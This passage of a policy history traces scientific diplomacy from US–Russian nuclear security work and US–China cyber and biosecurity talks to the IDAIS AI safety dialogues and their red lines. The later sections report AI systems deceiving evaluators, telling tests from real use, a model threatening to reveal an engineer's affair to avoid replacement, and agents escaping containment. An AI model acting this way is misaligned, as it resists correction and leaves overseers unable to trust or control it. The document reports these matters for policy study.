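By January 1995 a demonstration system was running at Arzamas-16, with equipment from both countries, to show other Russian institutes what was possible. In such systems, fences and metal doors protect nuclear material, seals and badges control who can reach it, and measuring instruments and databases track how much there is. By early 1996 eight institutes of the atomic energy ministry had joined, as had the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, where Hecker had seen an unarmed guard at a reactor that held a lot of highly enriched uranium.

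The Russians would not let Americans install equipment at some facilities, so the Russians installed it themselves. This protected their secrets, but some people in Washington thought it made the programme a failure. John Shaner of Los Alamos replied that a director who became more enthusiastic as the equipment was installed was more reassuring than one the Americans never met.

### How much the programme secured

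The Department of Energy set up a much larger programme in 1995 and took over the Pentagon's work on nuclear materials the following year. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit by the investigative office of the US Congress, gives the totals up to the end of September 2006:

| | Nuclear material | Nuclear warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Russia and other countries | Russia |
| US spending since the mid-1990s or earlier | About $1.3 billion | About $920 million |
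| Reported progress | 175 of 210 planned buildings "secured" | Work complete at 62 of 97 planned sites |

The 175 buildings held about 300 tonnes of material, roughly half of what the Americans thought needed better protection in the former Soviet Union. A bomb may need only 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

The auditors warned that the count of buildings was misleading. The department called a building "secured" once it had received quick improvements such as bricked-up windows and stronger locks, and 51 of the 175 still needed the rest of their upgrades. The plan also left out two sites that helped make Russian warheads and held hundreds of tonnes of material. Rosatom, the Russian nuclear agency, refused to let the Americans work there, even on less intrusive terms.

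GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) puts spending on nuclear material in Russia alone at more than $1 billion over two decades. By the end, the programme was working at 25 Russian sites. The auditors could not calculate how much of the planned work was complete because the department's records were incomplete.

### Decline and suspension

US access to Russian sites had been a problem for years. In 2001 GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* found that Russian fears of revealing secrets were delaying work on several hundred tonnes of material. In 2003 GAO saw little reason to expect better access, and in 2010 it questioned whether senior Russian leaders were committed to the cooperation. Russia was also recovering from the poverty of the 1990s, so it had less reason to accept foreign money and the inspectors who came with it.

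The agreement that gave the Nunn–Lugar work its legal basis expired in June 2013. Joint work on nuclear security continued under another treaty, and that September the two governments signed a new agreement on nuclear research. But after the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, both governments stopped authorising meetings between their weapons scientists. In December 2014, Russia ended almost all cooperation on nuclear security.

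Starting with the 2015 budget, Congress barred the Department of Energy from paying for new nuclear security work in Russia. The energy secretary could waive the ban, but no secretary had done so by 2020, when GAO listed the 2013 research agreement as suspended.

The two governments had also come to want different kinds of cooperation. Hecker's *Epilogue* (2023) to *Doomed to Cooperate*, a two-volume history first published in 2016, explains that Washington was still willing to work on security but withheld approval for joint work on science and nuclear energy, which Moscow wanted. Moscow no longer wanted help with security at its own sites. Each government treated the cooperation the other wanted as a favour. In the early 1990s the laboratories had avoided this problem by starting with physics, which interested both sides, and adding security later.

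### Hecker's account and the evidence

Hecker argues that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came true. There was no disaster, no weapon was stolen, and very little nuclear material was lost. He gives much of the credit to the scientists who worked together, and says they did so without compromising either country's secrets.

It is hard to know what would have happened without this cooperation. In 1996 Hecker thought Russian weapons scientists were unlikely to move to Iraq or Iran, because they were patriots. Joseph Pilat, a colleague at the same round table, thought that people had exaggerated both this danger and the risk of theft. If they were right, some of the disasters that did not happen were unlikely even without the cooperation.

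The audits offer better evidence of a smaller achievement, an improvement in Russian sites' ability to maintain their own security. Project teams rated this ability at each of the 25 sites. Between GAO's 2010 review and the last assessments, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half. Outside experts still told GAO that theft by insiders was the greatest threat and that Russian sites were probably not guarding against it adequately, but Americans can no longer visit the sites to check.

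Russian views are harder to find. *Doomed to Cooperate* includes testimony from more than 100 Americans and Russians, according to the Belfer Center, but they all took part in the cooperation. The Russian government refused to let GAO's auditors interview its officials for the 2020 report. At the 1996 round table, the Americans recalled that their Russian partners had wanted equality more than aid. Pavlovskii insisted that the Russians were not interested in welfare, and Belugin complained in 1992 of Americans who "talk, talk, talk but never do anything". Pilat warned that a significant minority in Russia regarded all such work with the United States as treason.

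### Which conditions were unusual

The scientists were state employees who needed permission at every stage, and they got it because the Soviet Union had collapsed. Arzamas-16 badly needed money and wanted recognition from Los Alamos, which could easily offer both. Neither American nor Chinese AI developers depend on the other country in this way, and most of them work for private companies. Shaner expected a much more complicated process even with China's nuclear weapons institutes, where Los Alamos was trying to build similar contacts by 1996.

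The laboratories' joint work also dealt with physical material. A site can weigh its plutonium to check whether any is missing, and detectors can catch a thief carrying it out. Someone who steals an AI model's parameters copies them and leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The nearest equivalents in AI might be counting the advanced chips that run the models or testing computer security together, but either could expose commercial and military secrets.

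The way the scientists prepared is easier to copy. Mullen and Zykov worked on their designs for almost two years while the official programme was stalled, so they could produce a plan within days of getting permission. AI experts could likewise prepare a procedure for reporting accidents or a method of testing models, if their governments let them discuss it in enough detail.

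## Unofficial US–China talks on cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear weapons

American weapons laboratories also tried to work with their Chinese counterparts in the 1990s, but the exchange ended after about four years amid charges of espionage. Since then, American and Chinese experts have held unofficial talks on cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. These talks are the closest precedents for those on AI, because they involve the same two countries and concern technologies that are mostly in private or university hands.

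### Nuclear scientists and the Cox Committee

In 1988 the US National Academy of Sciences' arms control committee, which already met Soviet scientists regularly, began talks with a group of Chinese scientists, several of whom worked at the institutes that designed China's nuclear weapons. The two groups discussed a nuclear test ban, missile defence and China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese physicists with experience of such talks later advised their government in the test ban negotiations of 1994 to 1996, and China signed the treaty in September 1996. As in the Soviet cases, the scientists' access to their government does not prove that they influenced its decision, because China had also just completed a series of tests and other governments were pressing it to join.

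In the mid-1990s, Los Alamos and two other American weapons laboratories started an exchange with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. Like the Russian programme, the exchange needed approval from both governments, so it was not Track II. In July 1998, at an institute in Beijing, the partners demonstrated a system for guarding and counting nuclear material.

By then a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Republican Christopher Cox, was investigating how China acquired American technology. The Cox Committee's declassified report of May 1999 charged that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads. It listed scientific visits among the ways China gathered secrets.

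American intelligence agencies had been more cautious a month earlier. They agreed that spying had helped China, but said China had also learned from conferences, publications, contacts with scientists, press leaks and its own research. They could not tell how much each source had contributed. Scholars at Stanford University later criticised the Cox report for factual errors and unwarranted conclusions. One of them, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, had taken part in the academies' talks with the Chinese, so he had a stake in defending such contacts.

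The affair ended the laboratory exchange. Congress restricted visits by scientists from countries it considered sensitive, and Chinese weapons scientists had little reason to return to hosts who might treat them as spies. Relations were already bad because American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that May. The two governments resumed cooperation on nuclear security in 2004 and opened a training centre near Beijing in 2016, but this work covered only civilian material. The academies' private talks continued, and in 2008 the two groups published a joint English–Chinese glossary of nuclear terms.

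### Talking about cyberattacks

The longest-running cyber dialogue was between the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). CICIR is a Beijing think tank under the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. A joint release reproduced in Lawfare's *US-China Cyber Dialogue* dates the first meeting to 2009, though CSIS (2011) gives 2010. Serving officials from both countries attended, which makes the dialogue Track 1.5.

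The participants discussed sovereignty, the use of force in cyberspace and a state's responsibility for attacks from its territory. They also worked through hypothetical attacks to see how each government might respond and what help it would expect from the other. Adam Segal, a regular American participant, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* that the press wrongly called these exercises "war games".

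eWeek reported that both groups favoured restricting cyberweapons and cooperating more on security, but had not agreed on any limits to cyber-espionage, the main dispute. After another round, Segal wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that mistrust was high and that there was "little clarity" about what the two sides could do to build trust. The Chinese felt that the Americans gave too little credit to China's national computer emergency response team.

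The EastWest Institute, a think tank in New York, brought together experts from the US and China to work on an easier subject, spam, which made up as much as 90 per cent of email and carried malicious code. The resulting *China-U.S. Bilateral Against Spam Report* (Rauscher and Zhou, 2011) proposed an international forum on spam and voluntary good practices for network operators and internet companies, according to ChinaFile's *Fighting Spam to Build Trust*.

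Zhou worked for the Internet Society of China, which Security Today's *U.S., China Cooperate on Fighting Spam* (2011) describes as government-controlled. Presidents Obama and Hu had called for cooperation on cybersecurity in January 2011. Rauscher said in the EastWest Institute's *Fighting Spam to Build Trust* (2011) that his group had started more than a year before that call, in anticipation of it. Neither government wanted its citizens to receive spam, so neither had to give anything up to agree on fighting it.

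### The 2015 undertaking on commercial hacking

American companies were more worried about Chinese hackers stealing their trade secrets. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for this kind of theft. China responded by leaving an official working group on cyber issues, according to The Daily Signal's *Rebooting the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue*. A year later the two governments' main annual dialogue produced 127 listed outcomes, none of which was an agreement on cyberspace (Segal, 2015).

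In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on foreigners responsible for serious cyberattacks, and at the end of August the press reported that his administration was preparing to use them against Chinese companies. In September, President Xi sent his security chief to Washington for several days of talks. On 25 September, during Xi's own visit, the two presidents promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage, or "knowingly support" others who did. The promise did not cover spying for national security.

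The American security company FireEye tried to measure the effect in *Redline Drawn* (2016), which covers 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It found 262 break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in American networks. The number of break-ins active in a month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). A long break-in could count toward the totals for several months.

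Private security executives and government advisers concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to a Reuters story in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). But the decline in hacking began in mid-2014, more than a year before China made the promise. FireEye saw a further drop shortly before Xi's visit and suspected that Beijing had arranged it to avoid embarrassment. The company attributed the longer decline to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure.

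The count is also an imperfect test of the undertaking because it includes spying of every kind and covers only what FireEye's own customers and products revealed. The EastWest Institute's *China-U.S. Relations in Cyberspace* (2016) noted that Chinese hackers had become more careful to cover their tracks, so some of the decline may reflect better concealment.

The improvement did not last. Even after the pledge, FireEye had seen 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its pledge. That December the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with stealing data from companies around the world, partly by breaking into firms that managed other companies' networks. It accused them of working with the Ministry of State Security, to which CICIR belongs. Beijing denied the charges.

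The threat of sanctions explains the timing of Beijing's commitment much better than the unofficial talks do. The talks had run for about six years without an agreement on espionage, but Beijing accepted a limit within weeks of the reports about sanctions. Chinese participants had probably heard many times that Washington distinguished spying for security from stealing for companies, but American officials also told them this directly.

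The talks may have contributed more to a less famous part of the 2015 agreement, in which the presidents set up a cybercrime hotline and a group of senior experts on rules for state behaviour. The group first met in May 2016. CSIS and CICIR had discussed crisis communication and such rules for years, so officials had earlier discussions to draw on, though there is no public evidence that they did.

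### The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines

American and Chinese scholars wrote a document on biosecurity that governments then took into treaty negotiations. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system, and much of the research that could produce them is ordinary medical science. A code of conduct for scientists is one way to discourage misuse.

According to Tianjin University, its Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy drafted the first version of a code of conduct for biological scientists, with support from two Chinese ministries. China and Pakistan submitted it to the Biological Weapons Convention's review conference in 2016. The centre was also talking to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore. In July 2019 the two universities held a symposium in Washington that about 100 experts and officials attended, according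 to CGTN's *U.S., Chinese scientists call for collaboration to ensure biosafety, biosecurity* (2019). The Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder, paid for the research behind the Johns Hopkins report on the exchange, *Biosafety and Biosecurity in the Era of Synthetic Biology* (Rivers, Cicero and colleagues, 2019).

The two universities began rewriting the code in earnest in January 2021 with the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a global network of scientific academies. The partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* describes online workshops in April and May, at which about 20 experts suggested changes. The organisers stayed in close touch with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. They took comments from scientists in more than 20 countries and finished the rewrite in July. Relations between Washington and Beijing were then very poor, partly because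 of the dispute over the origins of Covid-19.

The result is ten short principles. Under them, scientists should use biology for peaceful purposes, know the laws that apply to their work and guard against its misuse. They also cover training, the publication of findings and the duties of institutions. None of them requires a government to disclose or stop anything, which helps explain why the drafters could agree on them in six months.

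IAP's steering committee endorsed the guidelines that July on behalf of the organisation, which has more than 140 members. Mackby and Katakam (2023), in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, overstate this endorsement when they write that more than 140 academies had adopted the guidelines.

China then promoted the guidelines at the United Nations, and with Pakistan asked the next review conference to endorse them. Wang, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, presented them as part of China's attempt to play a larger role in biosecurity. The United States also supported them at the conference in late 2022. Diplomats had to agree by consensus, and their proposals became weaker with each attempt:

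| Date | Proposed wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Encourage states to adopt elements of the guidelines | Dropped from the final document |
| October 2025 | "Welcome" them as one useful model for voluntary use | The United States objected in December |
| August 2026 | "Acknowledge" them | Iran preferred "take note"; the United States proposed deleting the sentence |

In 2022, Russia wanted the conference to address its accusations about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Partly because of that dispute, delegates could not agree on a final declaration and adopted only a shorter set of decisions. The guidelines were not the main problem, and Tianjin University lists Russia among the countries that had spoken in favour of them a few weeks earlier.

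The later difficulty came from the United States, which would not accept a paragraph endorsing only these guidelines, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The report cites this as an example of how domestic political change alters a country's position. By August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), China would accept no wording weaker than "acknowledge". The working group's last scheduled session is due to open on 7 December 2026.

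Universities and academies can use the guidelines without a decision in Geneva. But the InterAcademy Partnership has argued that official support matters, and cites a code for chemists that the organisation implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention commissioned in 2015 and professional associations then used in training. The Biological Weapons Convention has only a small support unit. Endorsements show that institutions approve of the principles, but it is harder to establish whether any laboratory has changed its practice.

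### Which channels lasted

Governments often suspended official talks in retaliation for other actions. China left the cyber working group over the 2014 indictments. In July 2024 it halted official nuclear arms control talks, which had begun only the previous November, because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

Unofficial dialogues were easier to keep going than official ones. The CSIS–CICIR meetings continued after President Trump took office in 2017, and *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (Segal, 2017) reported that officials were still attending. A dialogue on healthcare met three times on Zoom during the pandemic and then in person in North Carolina in July 2023, according to the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2023). The healthcare dialogue held its tenth session two years later.

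Unofficial dialogues that depend on government money can end when a government withdraws it. One series on nuclear strategy ran with US government funding from the early 2000s until the Trump administration withdrew the money in 2019. The experts did not meet again until March 2024, in Shanghai. During those five years, China was rapidly enlarging its nuclear arsenal, and the two governments had no regular talks about it. After the Shanghai meeting, American participants said their Chinese counterparts had told them Beijing would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan.

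Organisers who now deal with AI have kept to dangers that neither government wants. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) held a biosecurity dialogue online in 2024 and in Beijing in November 2025. Their resulting *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) concentrates on preventing non-state actors from misusing biology. This is a sensible place to begin, but the spam report shows that experts can agree on a common enemy without making progress on what the two states do to each other.

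*Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) draws lessons for AI from two decades of international cyber policy. It lists the growing role of non-governmental experts as an achievement, and slow negotiations and weak enforcement as problems. The 2015 undertaking was especially hard to enforce because the two governments never agreed how to decide whether an intrusion broke it. FireEye found hackers taking files on navigation technology, which could have served a Chinese company or the Chinese armed forces. The undertaking prohibited theft for companies but allowed theft for the military, and an investigator who saw only the break-in could not tell which it was.

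## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and their joint statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are private meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists agree on a public statement about the dangers of advanced AI. Four people founded the series in October 2023. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The others are Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the internet company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. IDAIS participants have issued a statement after each of their five meetings, whereas the Brookings and Tsinghua teams published nothing for years.

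### Organisers, donors and guests

The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, runs the series. Its founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, helped organise the first meeting. Heide had studied China's AI progress and policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to his SCAI contributor profile, *Fynn Heide* (2025). The Forum began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced that the two had finished separating, though FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the Forum's board in a personal capacity.

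Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave the dialogues $500,000 in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* lists the gift among grants the committee makes without taking applications. The Packard Foundation added $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, according to the foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. The Forum accepts no money from companies that develop AI, but Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, so the dialogues are not wholly separate from the industry.

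Most of the guests are computer scientists, and the rest include scholars of AI governance, former politicians and company executives. A few serve in government or international bodies. For example, an official of Singapore's technology regulator signed the Venice statement, and an OECD official signed the first statement.

Chinese companies have been better represented than American ones. The chief executives of Zhipu AI and RealAI signed in Beijing, as did ByteDance's head of research. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but no signatory of the first four statements listed OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an employer. The scientists therefore agreed on limits for frontier AI with little involvement from the people who build the leading American models.

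In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels describes the participants as "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside. The description suits the professors better than the executives. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting. The organisers also tend to invite people who already take extreme risks seriously. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed none of the first four statements and thinks recent AI security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The "consensus" in the statements is an agreement among invited participants, and many AI researchers would not share it.

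### How the participants produce a statement

On the first day of the two-day Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists shared their research plans, discussed possible regulations and agreed on a statement. On the second day, they presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company chief executives. The organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic, but did not name them. In Shanghai, the scientists also briefed officials and executives after finishing their technical discussions.

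The first day's sessions in Venice covered warning thresholds, national AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. Policymakers arrived on the second day, and the scientists presented the statement to them. The statement is more than a thousand words long and contains detailed proposals, so the staff had probably drafted much of it beforehand. The staff also meet participants between dialogues. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a visit by Heide's team to Yao's college in March 2026, a month before the London meeting.

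The Venice text exists in two versions. Gardels published one in which independent funds for safety research would eventually reach a third of all spending on AI research and development. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) gives the target only as "a significant fraction". For a safety case, Gardels's version requires developers to show a low probability of harm in a way that others can understand, while IDAIS's requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. Somebody evidently revised the text around the time of the meeting.

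### The five meetings

| Date and place | Main demands | Notable signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2023, Ditchley Park, near Oxford | At least a third of AI research spending on safety | The four founders; Max Tegmark of MIT; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 10–11 March 2024, Beijing | Five red lines for AI systems | The four founders; Geoffrey Hinton; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister |
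| 5–8 September 2024, Venice | Safety as a global public good; emergency preparedness, safety assurance and verification | Bengio, Yao and Russell; Hinton; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland |
| 22–25 July 2025, Shanghai | Action on deception by AI systems; red lines that others can verify | The four founders; Hinton; Fu Ying; Sam Bowman of Anthropic |
| 17–19 April 2026, London | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | The four founders |

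The Ditchley meeting took place the day before governments opened their first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its spending target would have been hard to check because companies do not usually publish a separate budget for safety research, and much of the work, such as training with human feedback, has more than one purpose. A company could reach the target of one third by relabeling projects. The scientists repeated the target in Beijing, addressing it to both AI developers and government funders.

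### Can anyone test the Beijing red lines?

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The signatories wanted working tests for all five before any system came close to crossing a red line. Developers would have to use thorough experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems would not cross the red lines.

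**Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system must not be capable of making copies of itself, or of making itself better, unless people expressly agree to this and take part in it. Copying is fairly easy to test. Evaluators can put a model on an isolated network, give it access to its own parameters and see whether it can start a working copy on another machine. Improvement is harder to test, because the rule also covers building a new system of similar or greater ability. Engineers already use AI to write code for the next model, and someone who approves a long automated research run may not know everything the system will change. Evaluators would have to judge how much the humans contributed, which depends on both the company's working practices and its model.

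**Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". Evaluators can give a model a simulated job with chances to take passwords, money or computing power it does not need, and count how often it takes them. But the statement does not define "unduly", and an AI sales agent that asks for a larger advertising budget may just be doing its job. This rule also covers what a system does, whereas the rules on replication, cyberattacks and deception cover what it is able to do. Evaluators can prove that a system has an ability by seeing it succeed once, but they cannot prove that it will never misbehave, however many tests it passes.

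**Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers can test for such an increase by giving similar tasks to people with AI help and to people with only the internet. They cannot let volunteers make a dangerous pathogen, so they use written plans or harmless organisms and then have to estimate what the results mean for a real weapon. There is also no agreed figure for a "substantial" increase. The treaty clause is unclear because treaties bind governments, not software.

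**Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Evaluators can build a replica of a company's network and see how far a model gets without human help. This is probably the most practical of the five tests, although a replica may lack the defenders a real company has. The statement also sets no threshold for a serious loss.

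**Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines. A model that can hide its abilities can pass the tests for those lines. Models are learning to tell safety tests from real use, according to Fattahi (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of a scientific assessment that Bengio chairs. Evaluators can give a model a reason to fail a test and see whether its score drops, or look for signs of deception in its internal activity. These methods can catch some deception, but a model that deceived evaluators perfectly would get the same result as an honest one.

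The red lines are therefore more useful as a list of things to measure than as rules a regulator could apply now. The signatories also suggested how governments might enforce them. Each country would register models and training runs above a certain size or ability, and a country whose rules fell short of a global standard would lose access to other countries' markets. An international audit would decide which countries met the standard. The threat of losing market access would have little effect between the United States and China, because OpenAI and Anthropic already do not offer their models in China.

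### From red lines to safety cases and evidence of deception

In Venice, the scientists tried to turn the red lines into a procedure. They saw safety research as a public good, which benefits even those who do not pay for it, so each country is tempted to leave the cost to others. The signatories therefore wanted governments, philanthropists and companies to fund this research together, and to cooperate on it separately from their competition over more capable AI.

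They proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. Above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, like those engineers prepare in other hazardous industries. Governments could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic checks that could shut a model down if someone used it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

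National authorities would also prepare for emergencies together. An international body would make sure that countries registered powerful models, reported incidents and agreed on "tripwires", warning signs that would trigger a response. For verification, the scientists suggested independent audits, software records and devices built into AI chips. One aim was to let a government check another country's declarations of large training runs without learning that country's secrets. These methods still needed research, so no government could have used them to enforce a treaty in 2024.

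By the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, the scientists had more evidence that their fear of deception was realistic. They wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to keep them safe and under control. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported on a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 worked at a fictional company. When the model was given information that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, it often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had designed the artificial scenario to leave the model few other options, so the test showed that a model could behave this way, but not how often one would in ordinary use.

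The Shanghai signatories asked governments to require safety tests from developers, along with monitoring before and after release. They also called for verifiable red lines, an international body to coordinate the standards, and research on systems that are safe by design. Much of this repeats the Venice statement, but new evidence let the scientists describe deception as something that researchers had observed.

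### The London statement

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the London meeting, which took place at the Royal Society. The scientists turned to the risk of people using AI to do harm. They predicted that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement in Chinese and English, but the two versions differ in places, including on how much money and how many lives are at stake.

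The signatories based the prediction on what frontier models could already do. They said these models could complete coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Many more people would be able to attack a hospital or an electricity grid, which once required a well-funded organisation. The signatories thought some damage was now likely because preparation had started too late, but that quick action could still keep it from becoming a disaster for society as a whole.

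On this description, the leading models had reached or were very close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. Yet the London statement does not mention the red lines. It recommends thresholds of cyber ability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. Governments and developers would set these thresholds together in a "legal compact", because the signatories did not think voluntary promises were enough. This demand is more modest than the one in Beijing, since a developer could release a dangerous model once defenders had had time to prepare. A government also seems more likely to accept it.

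The London measures for closed models, which people can use only through the developer, differ from those for open-weight models:

| | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Early access for trusted defenders; identity checks on users of the most capable models; monitoring for misuse | Testing and delayed release, which matter more here because nobody can recall the model |
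| Biological misuse | Training to refuse dangerous requests; access only for verified users; targeted monitoring | Removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data; research on better safeguards |

Since users can train an open-weight model to stop refusing, the signatories preferred that it never learn the most dangerous biology. They admitted that filtering the training data would only slow the spread of this knowledge, because someone could add the missing material by training the model further. They therefore also asked governments to protect the most worrying data on pathogens. They did not propose filtering against cyberattacks. It would probably work poorly there, because finding a software flaw to exploit takes much the same skills as finding one to repair.

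These measures would not affect the two countries equally. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. A mandatory delay would apply to both, but a Chinese developer that relied on open release would have fewer safeguards to offer in exchange for permission.

Other recommendations depend less on the type of model. The signatories proposed that the United States, China and other leading countries each develop their own capacity to test frontier models, so that none would have to show secret results to a rival. They also proposed that these countries share signs of AI-enabled attacks. For biology, they recommended tiered oversight, like the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. They also called for mandatory screening of orders at companies that make DNA and similar molecules, so that a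 customer could not buy the parts of a dangerous virus. For the longer term, they wanted public money to replace old software and to rewrite important programs in languages that prevent common errors.

### Events since London

The one-year forecast runs until April 2027, and even then it may be hard to judge, because the scientists did not say which capabilities they meant by "certain" or what counts as state-level. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a similar warning, saying that frontier AI would transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." CARE's *Intelligence agencies warn that AI is months away from causing havoc* (2026) quotes their joint statement, in which they single out important systems that run on old or unsupported software. Such systems are also a weakness in the London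 plan, because a few extra months before a model's release would not help a hospital that cannot update its computers.

The scientists in London were right that frontier models would soon be dangerous in cyberspace, but they paid less attention to what the models might do without a malicious user. They mentioned loss of control over autonomous systems only as one of the broader risks ahead. Bengio later told the Security Council that AI agents had escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks. These were among the most alarming incidents of 2026, and no criminal or terrorist had directed the agents.

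Governments and companies have not adopted the legal compact. At the White House in September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with no formal means of enforcement. A month later, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Hinton, argued that voluntary commitments were inadequate. They asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considered the bloc's existing AI Act sufficient for the risks from rogue systems.

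There has been more progress on testing. Two days before the scientists published their letter, the Trump administration lifted a block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. The block shows how much even a close ally can depend on Washington to test frontier models, and it supports the London advice that countries develop their own capacity.

American and Chinese officials have also started talking again. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, a month after the London meeting, the two governments agreed to begin new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national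 security. The idea resembles the incident reporting in the Venice statement, but the resemblance alone does not show that the scientists influenced it.

### Why the subject changed

The statements began with research funding in 2023, focused on loss of control in 2024 and 2025, and turned to misuse by third parties in 2026. This was a change of emphasis, since two of the Beijing red lines already dealt with weapons and cyberattacks. But the Beijing rule on cyberattacks was about an AI system acting alone, whereas the London statement was mainly about people using AI systems.

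The simplest explanation is that the technology changed. In 2024 an AI system that could attack a power grid was still a future prospect, but by April 2026 the signatories thought one was nearly here. The Singapore AI Safety Institute noticed the same trend. In a document from a meeting held a month after the one in London, it names the spread of capable AI agents and the growth of misuse among the main developments of the past year.

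Misuse is also an easier subject for the two governments because scientists can ask both to act against non-state actors without accusing either, as NTI and CACDA did in their biosecurity statement of February 2026. In London, the scientists defined non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, which leaves out the two countries' own military hackers. The earlier talks on spam also avoided accusing either government, but they too left out military hackers.

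The London argument had also been circulating among some of the same people. The signatories wrote that AI makes it easier to cause harm and increases the amount of harm possible. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which Yao and Zeng Yi signed, makes the same two points about biology. Meanwhile, governments had begun to talk more about security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and a few months later the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its institute. Scientists who wanted officials to listen had reason to begin with attacks on infrastructure, just as the leaders of Pugwash had worked on problems that governments already recognised.

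It is less likely that loss of control had become too sensitive to discuss with Beijing. President Xi told the World AI Forum in 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the American research institute MIRI, collects this and similar remarks. MIRI wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, so it has an interest in finding such signals, but Xi's speech was public.

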